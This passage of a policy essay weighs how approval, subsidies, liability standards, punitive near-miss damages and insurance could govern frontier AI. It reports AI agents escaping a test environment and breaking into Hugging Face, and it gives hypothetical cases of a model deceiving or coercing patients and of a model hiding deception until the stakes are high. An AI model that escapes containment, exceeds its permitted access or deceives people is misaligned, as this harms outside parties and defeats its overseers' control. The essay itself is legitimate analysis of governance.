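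The best policy that Guerreiro and colleagues find has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the authority allows immediate release. Otherwise it permits a trial with a limited number of users and uses the results to decide whether the developer may sell to everyone.

Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a trial at least as large as the authority permits and runs one of exactly the permitted size. The authority therefore doesn't need to find out what developers believe. The policy also works when developers have limited funds, because it doesn't depend on collecting damages.

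A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but it also exposes the population to more of it. The chance that a trial succeeds in revealing the harm is

(trial size / κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that makes success certain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small trials reveal more. The best trial size is then

κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ if the formula gives more than that. Λ is the information benefit-cost ratio. It divides the expected benefit, per person in the population, of deciding with the results in hand by the expected net harm from adding one user to the trial. Both amounts take account of how much the short run and the long run matter.

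The formula becomes simpler if α is 0.5 and only a release to the whole population is certain to reveal the harm, so that κ equals N. A trial on a share m of the population then succeeds with probability √m, and its net value is proportional to Λ√m − m, which is highest when m = (Λ/2)². If adding a user does $100 of expected net harm and the results would be worth $40 per person, Λ is 0.4 and the best trial covers 4% of users. If Λ is 1, the best trial covers 25%. An optimistic developer that thought Λ was 1 when it was really 0.4 would expose about six times as many people as it should.

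Even the best trial can fail to reveal the harm. In the two-period model, the chance that a trial reveals it is the square root of the share of users included, so a trial on 4% of users has only a 20% chance. The other 80% of the time, the authority learns nothing and refuses full release, because the expected harm was already too high to approve release without a trial. A real authority could extend the trial, which the two-period model doesn't allow. But people who write approval rules should still expect many inconclusive trials and specify what happens after one.

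### Why the 2023 version found approval insufficient

In the November 2023 version of the same paper, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that approval alone could not reach the social optimum. In that version, the developer also chose how novel to make its system. More novel systems were more useful, but their harm was harder to predict.

Approval stopped any system whose harm turned out to exceed its benefits. But an approved system could still harm other people, and the developer ignored this harm when deciding what to build. The developer therefore chose too much novelty, even though it knew the authority would block the worst systems.

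One proposed solution is to require trials and make the developer pay for harm, without requiring approval. In the model, a trial on a tiny group reveals the harm perfectly, so the developer knows what it would owe before full release. It then withdraws a harmful system even if it can pay no more than its revenue. Mandatory trials and liability together produce the optimal outcome whenever a trial is worth running.

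By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had revised their model so that developers no longer chose the level of novelty and were more optimistic than society. Under these assumptions, damages failed and approval succeeded, a result the May 2026 version keeps. The reversal came from the changed assumptions, not from new evidence about AI.

Each version describes part of a frontier developer's situation, because the developer chooses what to build and may also be too optimistic about it. Approval at release can correct the optimism, but it comes too late to affect what gets built. To influence that choice, a government also needs damages or some control over development. Neither version combines the two problems, so it is unclear how close approval plus damages would come to the optimum.

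### A regulator with sound beliefs

The 2026 model evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs, which it assumes the authority shares. A real authority can be wrong. If it expects $200 of harm per user when the true figure is $50, it blocks a system that would have produced a net gain of $50 per user, and the public never sees this loss.

Officials also have their own reasons to be cautious. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who knows that others will judge the decision in hindsight. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is expected. Officials can expect an inquiry if they approve a harmful model, but usually not if they delay a useful one.

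Industry influence, however, is one reason to keep liability alongside approval, since a developer that wins over the regulator still has to face a court. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares environmental regulation that companies can influence with liability that extends to their lenders or insurers. It finds that either system can be better, depending partly on how strongly companies influence the regulator. This is a serious concern for AI because frontier developers have far more money and expertise than most agencies.

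### Releases that nobody can reverse

The two-stage policy depends on the authority being able to stop a system after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which a trial can't inform any later decision, so the authority permits release if the expected benefit to society exceeds the expected harm.

This is too simple for open-weight models, because a developer can first offer such a model on its own computers and release the weights months later. The authority can therefore require a reversible trial before it decides whether to allow the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

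Withdrawing a model can also be possible but expensive, for instance when hospitals and banks have built their software around it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study such decisions in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. In their analysis, the regulator learns the effects of a merger only after it happens, when undoing it is costly, and in some circumstances should commit in advance not to reopen the case. For AI, the power to recall a model is less useful if a recall would cause serious disruption, so the evidence before release matters more.

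### Trials that reveal the danger

The strongest doubt about the policy is whether trials would limit harm and reveal danger. In the model, total harm is proportional to the number of users, so a trial on 4% of the population causes about 4% of the harm. This is plausible for fraud or political polarisation, but a single user could be enough to start a pandemic. In that case, a trial of any size might cause the whole disaster, and a trial that went well would be weak evidence of safety, because the one dangerous user might not have taken part.

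Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of the limited trials they have in mind. But Anthropic chose organisations that wanted to fix software flaws, so the release could reveal little about what criminals would do with the model.

For rare and extreme dangers, an authority would do better to require red-teaming and uplift trials under controlled conditions. The model leaves out these tests for simplicity. The two-stage structure still makes sense with them, because the authority can demand evidence and then decide. However, the formula for trial size no longer applies.

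These limits don't justify relying on damages alone. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves say that damages work well when developers know much more than officials, the two sides roughly agree about the risk, and courts can trace the harm and collect payment. Those conditions hold reasonably well for everyday failures but poorly for catastrophes. The best starting point is therefore liability for all frontier models, plus approval for those that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

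### Paying developers to be careful

A government can also reward safety instead of punishing harm or withholding permission. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for this approach partly because American politicians are more willing to offer tax credits than to impose new duties. He also thinks rewards could produce better tests and safeguards, which later laws could then require.

Among other measures, Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for working on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs. Drug companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel sees the same problem of priorities at OpenAI, which promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had at the time and, he reports, delivered 1% to 2%.

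A subsidy can be a cheap way to get a test done. In the worked example, the test costs $1 billion and is worth $8 billion to society, but the developer with limited funds values it at only $0.64 billion. A subsidy of slightly more than $0.36 billion would persuade that developer to test. However, a developer that pays no damages would need the full $1 billion, and some subsidies would go to developers that would have tested anyway.

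Subsidies are much less suited to getting developers to hold back a dangerous model. The developer of the unfixable model with a 2% risk of disaster expects to gain $2 billion and lose $0.8 billion from releasing it, so the government would have to pay the developer more than $1.2 billion to hold it back. Other developers would then have a reason to build dangerous models, or exaggerate the danger of existing ones, to collect the same payment.

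Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as safety research. A developer could relabel ordinary work as safety research, since much of what makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable. Arbel acknowledges this risk and proposes audits. He adds that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so they would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company could still claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway.

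He suggests a different remedy for safety methods that rivals can copy, which is to let the inventor patent them but require it to license them to everyone at a modest price. This could solve the problem of the five developers that would all benefit from one test. If one developer ran the $1 billion test, it would need slightly more than $90 million from each of the other four to more than cover its $360 million shortfall. The results are worth $640 million to each of them, so they should be willing to pay. However, patents protect inventions, and many test results would not qualify.

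Customers could also receive a tax credit, perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI services that meet a safety standard. This would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to meet the standard. Arbel also proposes public awards. He points out that workplaces in a US government safety recognition scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, but safer workplaces are also more likely to join one.

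Government purchasing comes closest to approval. An agency that buys only from developers that have tested their models properly denies revenue to those that haven't. If government contracts brought the developer with limited funds $0.5 billion in profit, the test would be worth $1.14 billion to it, so it would pay for it. But it would still release the unfixable model, because even after losing the $0.5 billion, it would expect to come out $0.7 billion ahead.

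## Setting the standard of liability

A government that relies on liability, whether or not it also requires approval, has to decide what a victim must prove in court. If the victim has less to prove, the developer should expect to pay more often. The choice also affects which precautions are worth the developer's money and whether the threat of a lawsuit influences the decision to release a model.

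### What a victim must prove

In the United States, someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. This harm is usually injury or property damage, so a shop that loses a day's sales because a cyberattack shut down its payment provider often gets no compensation.

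Product liability covers harm from defective products. In many states, a victim who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, so the case is much like a negligence case. Courts elsewhere consider whether the product was less safe than ordinary customers expect. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies considerably between states. In 2024 they found little case law on whether software counts as a product, and it usually didn't unless it came inside a physical product. That may be changing, since in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit brought after a teenager's suicide.

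Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove harm and causation, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

### How the standard changes testing

American courts often judge care by comparing costs, an approach that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this approach, it is negligent to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the worked example, the test costs $1 billion and prevents $8 billion of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

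Suppose for now that the developer can pay the full $500 billion. Under a negligence rule, if it skips the test, it faces a 2% chance of owing that sum, or $10 billion on average. If it runs the test, it owes nothing, even for a flaw that the test misses. A negligence rule is therefore enough to get the developer to run this test.

It works less well for a weaker test. If the test had only a 40% chance of finding the flaw, it would still prevent $4 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion. But a victim usually has to prove that the developer's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, and this test would probably have missed the flaw. The developer can therefore skip it and expect to win in court. Some American courts award damages for a lost chance, but mostly in medical cases. This is a serious gap for AI, because many tests for dangerous abilities are probably worth running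 even though they miss more than they find.

Negligence also gives a developer little reason to take precautions that a court cannot see. A judge can find out whether a company ran a standard test much more easily than whether it assigned its best people to the red team, or whether they stopped looking after the first clean result. In the example, a 0.4% chance of disaster remains after the original test, so the expected harm is $2 billion. If $0.3 billion of extra work would halve that chance, a strictly liable developer does the work because it saves $1 billion in expected damages. Under negligence, the developer does it only if a court would notice that it hadn't been done.

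Negligence may also fail to deter the release of a dangerous model. Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence does not discourage people from doing too much of a dangerous activity, as long as they do it carefully. A careful driver, for example, doesn't pay for the accidents that come from driving more miles. Likewise, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution may owe nothing for the harm done by a model that is still dangerous. Under strict liability, the developer would weigh all the expected harm against what it would earn from the release.

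| Decision of a developer that can pay for all the harm | Best for society | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion test that finds the flaw 80% of the time | Run it | Runs it | Runs it |
| $1 billion test that finds the flaw 40% of the time | Run it | Skips it | Runs it |
| $0.3 billion of extra work that no court would notice | Do it | Skips it | Does it |
| Unfixable model with a 2% risk, worth $2 billion | Hold it back | Releases it | Holds it back |

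The table makes strict liability look better than it is, because few developers could pay $500 billion. The developer with $40 billion to lose would release the unfixable model under either standard.

### Where claims fail

The first obstacle is duty, because judges sometimes refuse to apply the duty of reasonable care that everyone owes strangers to a whole class of cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of gun manufacturers. Some courts have shielded them from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society or too hard for courts to administer. States disagree about whether gun manufacturers owe this duty, and they could just as easily disagree about AI developers.

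A victim who shows that the developer owed them a duty of care must then identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Industry standards and safety statutes can supply one, but for a new kind of danger there may be no accepted precaution. Researchers don't yet know how to make a model reliably safe, and courts don't normally treat not building the model as an alternative.

Causation can be even harder to prove, because victims may not be able to trace the harm to a particular model. Even if they can, the developer can blame the company that modified the model, the business that built a product on it or the person who gave it instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) does damage.

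In misuse cases, the developer can also argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the harm. Courts now tend to accept this only if the misuse was unforeseeable. That is difficult for frontier developers to argue, because their own safety policies describe the misuse they fear. A company that has published a threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, can hardly call that misuse unforeseeable. Some judges will still dismiss such cases for the reasons they gave in the gun cases. Otherwise, a jury will decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

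Lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most viable claims end in a settlement that creates no precedent. A developer deciding in 2026 how much to test therefore has little case law to guide it. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to identify a better precaution the developer could have taken. The victim would still have to trace the harm to the model, though, and the developer could still blame a criminal who misused it.

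### Whether developers should be strictly liable

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that developers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness, for at least some kinds of AI harm. He thinks carelessness will usually be too hard to prove, for the reasons above, and that developers will take too many risks unless they pay for the harm they cause to outsiders. Courts could impose strict liability by adding the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Weil thinks a state legislature could also require it by statute. An important advantage of a statute is that developers would know in advance what they will owe, whereas a court can change its rule only when a case reaches it, which may be after a disaster.

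It seems doubtful that courts will adopt strict liability for frontier AI on their own. In deciding whether to apply it to an activity, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how unusual the activity is and how much good it does. Few companies train frontier models and the risks could be very large, which supports Weil's argument, but the models are also useful, which counts against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. The doctrine would therefore apply more readily to an accident inside a developer's laboratory than to harm from published weights, even though publishing weights is irreversible.

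The main economic objection is that strict liability would block useful models. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to its developer and $10 billion to everyone, including the developer, and has a 1% chance of causing the $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so releasing the model benefits society. But a strictly liable developer that could pay the damages would expect to lose $3 billion and would hold the model back. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it.

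This objection is correct, but its importance depends on how much of a model's benefit its developer can collect through prices, which nobody has measured well. A government could subsidise the benefits that reach other people, though it would have to estimate them. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, I expect too many releases to be a bigger problem than too few, because the developer's limited funds would keep it from paying most of the damages.

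A second objection is that strict liability for developers could make users less careful. A business that connects an AI agent to its customers' bank accounts can prevent many accidents by limiting what the agent may do, but it has less reason to do so if the developer always pays. Courts can address this under strict liability by reducing a careless user's own compensation and making users pay their share of the harm to others.

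Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, say existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Negligence has advantages in a fast-moving field, because a court can judge each case on its facts and the standard of care rises as testing improves. But the legal experts in Eastland's article doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to use against harm by AI agents.

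Strict liability is easiest to justify for accidents during a developer's internal testing. The developer alone controls the test, no user shares the blame, and the people endangered are strangers who gain nothing from it. The case for strict liability is weaker for everyday mistakes by a released model, because customers can take precautions too and much of the benefit goes to the public.

### Protection in return for meeting standards

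Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, would move the law in the opposite direction for misuse. He compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't pay when someone commits fraud over the phone. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these organisations, submit to its yearly audits and receive a certificate. Victims could not sue a certified developer over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

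A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or by failing to comply with the standards. If the commission revoked an organisation's licence, every developer that organisation had certified would also lose protection. Ball also suggests that full protection could stop at some level of damage, such as $500 million. Above that, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection at all.

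Ball would keep liability for loss of control, meaning cases where a model acts against its developer's wishes. One of his examples is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. Loss of control may be hard to separate from misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. This looks like loss of control because the user never asked for a crime, but it would look more like misuse if the user had told the model to ignore the rules.

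Ball's main reason for using private organisations is that he expects them to keep up with the technology better than an agency could. He also worries that industries and unions would lobby a single powerful regulator to slow AI down for their own purposes. He has pointed to a precedent in the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, where competing private advisers vet the firms that want to list.

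The telephone comparison is weak, since a telephone gives a criminal no expertise and its maker has few ways to screen out fraud. An AI developer can test for dangerous skills and filter requests. The proposal could still increase testing. If a standard required the $1 billion test, a developer might run it to keep its protection from misuse suits, even when no victim could have proved negligence. But if the standard left the test out, a certified developer could skip it without fearing those suits. The effect on testing therefore depends on how demanding the standards are. Developers would choose, and presumably pay, the organisations that set them, so an organisation could attract more business by being lenient.

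The commission's power to revoke licences discourages this, but an organisation might risk losing future fees to earn fees now. One remedy is to make each organisation deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it certifies carelessly. Another is to publish the test methods and results so that outsiders can compare the standards. Even with both remedies, it would be unwise to extend the protection to catastrophic misuse, where a lenient standard would do the most damage.

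### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident closely resembles a hypothetical that van der Merwe and colleagues wrote two years earlier, in which a computer worm made by a model escapes from a company's test environment. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence.

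The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws rather than on negligence. One is the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. The other lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which traditionally means something like a blocked road or a polluted river. The alleged nuisance here is the danger that OpenAI's testing creates for anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

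These claims avoid several of the usual obstacles. The state doesn't have to find a victim who can prove a financial loss, and the harm didn't depend on a criminal misusing OpenAI's models. Causation is also unusually clear, because nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The state still has to show that OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs of escape in the weeks before. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

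California wants a court order to end the nuisance and change how OpenAI works, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, some by independent investigators.

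Nuisance suits against companies have a mixed record. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. That objection applies less to California's claim, which concerns OpenAI's own experiments rather than a product it sold.

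The court order could affect testing more than the money would. If a judge required secure test environments and constant monitoring, the order would be close to regulation, but it would apply to one company and come after an accident. Because the suit accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models carelessly, not of testing them too little, a developer could respond by running fewer tests of dangerous abilities. A well-designed order would discourage careless testing without giving developers a reason to test less.

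Other suits rely on more familiar claims. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over harms from ChatGPT. The claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case may therefore show how a court applies several standards to the same conduct. A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

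### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have started to write liability rules specifically for AI, but as of December 2026 none of the main proposals is law. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

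A law meant to correct an externality should help third parties. Customers can switch to another developer, and their contracts may settle in advance who pays for what, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks has neither option. The effect of easier lawsuits on testing depends on which obstacle the law removes. If victims no longer had to prove carelessness, developers would have a reason to take precautions that courts cannot see. If victims got help tracing the harm to its source, developers would expect to pay more often under any liability standard.

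Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that covers hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that both developers and operators would face civil and criminal liability under the bill.

Two other drafts would change the relationship between federal and state law. The Trump America AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, which Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes as a move towards product liability. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models but leave common-law remedies in place, according to Hujber. Victims could still sue for negligence, but would probably find it harder to use a breach of a state's AI safety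 law as evidence of carelessness.

Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills for the new Congress on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The president, who opposes robust regulation, would still need to sign any bill, but his administration supports liability, which may make the liability provisions easier to pass.

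### The European Union's new directive

The European Union is already moving to a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

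A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive also reduces the problems of proof that defeat many American claims. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that the product was likely to have been defective, or that the defect was likely to have caused the damage.

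The developer cannot reduce what it owes a victim by pointing out that a third party also contributed to the damage. This should help victims in some misuse cases, but they must still establish a defect, and it is unclear whether a model is defective because it helped a determined criminal.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. So a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim, and many of the losses from a large cyberattack would not be covered.

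Under the directive, a developer is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence is hard to establish, because the European Court of Justice held in 1997, under the earlier directive, that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced accessible at the time, whatever the industry normally does. A developer that skips a published test cannot claim that a flaw was undiscoverable if the test would have revealed it. The defence therefore largely preserves the incentive to search for defects with known methods.

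The defence does much more damage to the incentive to invent new methods. Suppose that no existing test can find the flaw in the worked example, but that a developer could spend $1 billion to invent one that would find it 80% of the time. Suppose also that the developer can pay for all the harm and that the directive covers all of it. Without the defence, the new test would save the developer $8 billion in expected damages. With the defence, the developer already owes nothing, so the test would save it nothing. The developer could even lose by inventing the test, because a flaw that the test missed might then count as discoverable. The 0.4% chance of such a flaw could add as much as $2 billion to its expected damages.

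A developer can also lose the defence after release because of knowledge that emerges while it still controls the product, as it does when a model runs on its own computers. A developer that offers a model online therefore has a reason to follow new research and run new tests on models it has already released.

Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of products if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. Removing it for frontier models would restore developers' reason to invent tests, but also discourage some useful releases. A government that prefers to keep the defence could pay outside researchers to develop and publish new tests, each of which would narrow the defence for every developer.

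## Making liability count when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

In the worked example, the developer can pay only $40 billion of the $500 billion harm. The remedies are all meant to make the developer bear some of the remaining $460 billion earlier, while it can still pay.

### Why the unpaid part doesn't deter

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident as if it cost $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

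Suppose the developer in the worked example could take a precaution that reduced the cost of the disaster from $500 billion to $100 billion. With a 2% chance of disaster, this would save society $8 billion on average but save the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $40 billion in a disaster of either size.

The problem is somewhat smaller under negligence, because a developer that runs the $1 billion test then owes nothing. It will test if it has more than $50 billion to lose, rather than the $62.5 billion needed under strict liability, since 2% of $50 billion is the cost of the test. The developer with $40 billion skips the test under both rules.

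A developer that can pay at most $40 billion in damages won't voluntarily buy enough insurance to cover a $500 billion disaster. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, full cover would cost at least $10 billion, and $9.2 billion of that would pay for harm that the developer could otherwise leave to the victims.

In the worst disasters, even the $40 billion may be impossible to collect. A catastrophe that killed much of the population might leave no working courts and few people to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

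### Damages for near misses

Weil would therefore use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In one of his examples, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining, and they fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky that the flaw came to light through such limited harm.

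If training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would pay a millionth of the total value of all human lives. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the developer would pay $80 billion.

Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each victim who sues receives punitive damages of

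S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that no lawsuit could make the developer pay for. In the worked example, it is 0.02 × $460 billion, or $9.2 billion. CP is this victim's loss, and CT is the total expected loss of all victims with workable claims.

EP is the elasticity that measures how much the precautions that would have protected this victim also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the victim's expected loss also halve the risk, EP is 1. If those precautions reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this elasticity across all the victims.

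Suppose victims can expect to lose $100 million in total. People the model deceived lose $25 million, with an elasticity of 1, and customers harmed by an ordinary software fault lose $75 million, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity, weighted by losses, is 0.4. The deceived people then receive $5.75 billion and the customers $3.45 billion. Deception costs the developer five times as much per dollar of loss as the software fault, because it is a better sign of catastrophic risk.

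The court would estimate N from what the developer knew, or reasonably should have known, when it trained or released the model. The near miss would not raise the estimate, because nobody knew about it then.

CT should also be an estimate from that time. Weil suggests that a jury could instead add up the losses that occurred, because the developer will probably have withdrawn the model. But this makes the awards too small when near misses are rare. If the model had only an 8% chance of causing a near miss, the developer would pay $9.2 billion 8% of the time, or about $0.7 billion on average instead of $9.2 billion.

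The right award therefore depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe, the award for each must be a fiftieth of the missing $460 billion, or $9.2 billion, which the developer can pay. If testing prevents 80% of near misses as well as 80% of catastrophes, the test is worth about $8 billion to the developer, the same as it is worth to society.

If there are only four near misses for every catastrophe, the award for each must be $115 billion, more than a developer with $40 billion can pay. The awards would still help, because the developer would lose its $40 billion in a near miss as well as in a catastrophe. The test would then be worth about $3.2 billion to the developer, which would run it. The developer would also hold back the unfixable model once the risk of catastrophe exceeded 1%, rather than 5% without the awards, though this is still above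 society's threshold of 0.4%.

### Objections to punishing near misses

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts will find enough accidents closely related to the catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that some near misses will occur, but nobody knows how many near misses to expect per catastrophe, and a catastrophe could come without any.

Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train a model not to deceive people in small ways that they would notice, while leaving it willing to deceive them when the stakes are much higher. Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers would have a strong incentive to do this, so he would give the elasticity heavy weight. That weighting works if some of the most revealing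 accidents still lead to lawsuits. If the developer has suppressed all of them, there is no victim to receive damages, so the developer pays nothing.

Juries would also have to estimate very small probabilities. Weil would have experts consider each route to a catastrophe and estimate the chance that the model is able to follow it, then the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances are 10% and 20%, the risk from that route is 2%. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they identify gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed some.

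Modest disagreements about those chances would greatly change the awards. An expert who halved both would cut the estimated risk to 0.5% and N from $9.2 billion to $2.3 billion. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary widely, and suspects that developers would consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

The most serious legal obstacle to Weil's proposal in the United States is the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which a legislature cannot override. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. A $9.2 billion award for a near miss that did $10 million of damage would be 920 times the compensation. The proposal would also apply to developers that were neither malicious nor reckless. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but a legislature could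 change that rule.

Economic theory supports part of Weil's idea. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. They find that making a company pay more than the harm its ordinary accidents cause can benefit society even if it reduces research, because the company then gives the product less autonomy. They also find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the best outcome when research reduces the product's general risk.

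Liability cannot do this when companies can aim their research at the extreme risk. In the version that *The Economic Journal* published in 2026, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can then perform better. One likely reason is that higher damages for ordinary accidents reward only research that makes those accidents less common. If the $1 billion test could find only a flaw that never causes small accidents, near-miss damages would add nothing to its $0.64 billion value, and the developer would skip it. Tests of whether a model can help people make biological weapons may be like this, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic might never cause smaller harms.

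### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can give a developer a reason to test a model even if a near miss never occurs. The developer pays the premium either way, and if the insurer charges less for a tested model, the saving can cover the cost of the test.

Suppose a test costs $1 billion and reduces a model's chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 0.4%. If the law requires $62.5 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the test lowers the developer's premium from $1.25 billion to $0.25 billion. The saving equals the cost of the test, so $62.5 billion is the break-even level of cover if lower premiums are the developer's only reason to test. If the developer would also lose $40 billion of its own in the disaster, $22.5 billion of cover is enough.

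The table compares near-miss damages with insurance for the developer that has $40 billion, assuming that premiums match the risk and that the developer loses its own money once the damages exceed the cover.

| Rule | What the $1 billion test is worth to the developer | Holds back an unfixable model above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $0.64 billion | 5% |
| Near-miss damages, 4 near misses per catastrophe | $3.2 billion | 1% |
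| Near-miss damages, 50 near misses per catastrophe | $8 billion | 0.4% |
| $22.5 billion of insurance | $1 billion | 3.2% |
| $62.5 billion of insurance | $1.64 billion | 2% |
| $460 billion of insurance | $8 billion | 0.4% |

These benefits disappear if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance tends to increase care when insurers can observe it and reduce it otherwise. A developer with full cover at a fixed premium loses nothing by skipping the test. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear of weakening deterrence in this way.

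An insurer, like a court, would struggle to judge how hard the red team searched for dangers. It could send its own testers, but it would then need some of the same scarce experts that a regulator would need.

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they release frontier models. This avoids the insurer's problem but excludes companies that should be free to operate. Suppose a company with $10 billion has a model with a 0.01% chance of causing the $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million, which the company could easily pay, yet a rule that demanded $62.5 billion in assets would shut it out. Shavell finds that, for this reason, the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. In AI, a high requirement would also protect the largest developers from competition.

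### Whether anyone will sell the cover

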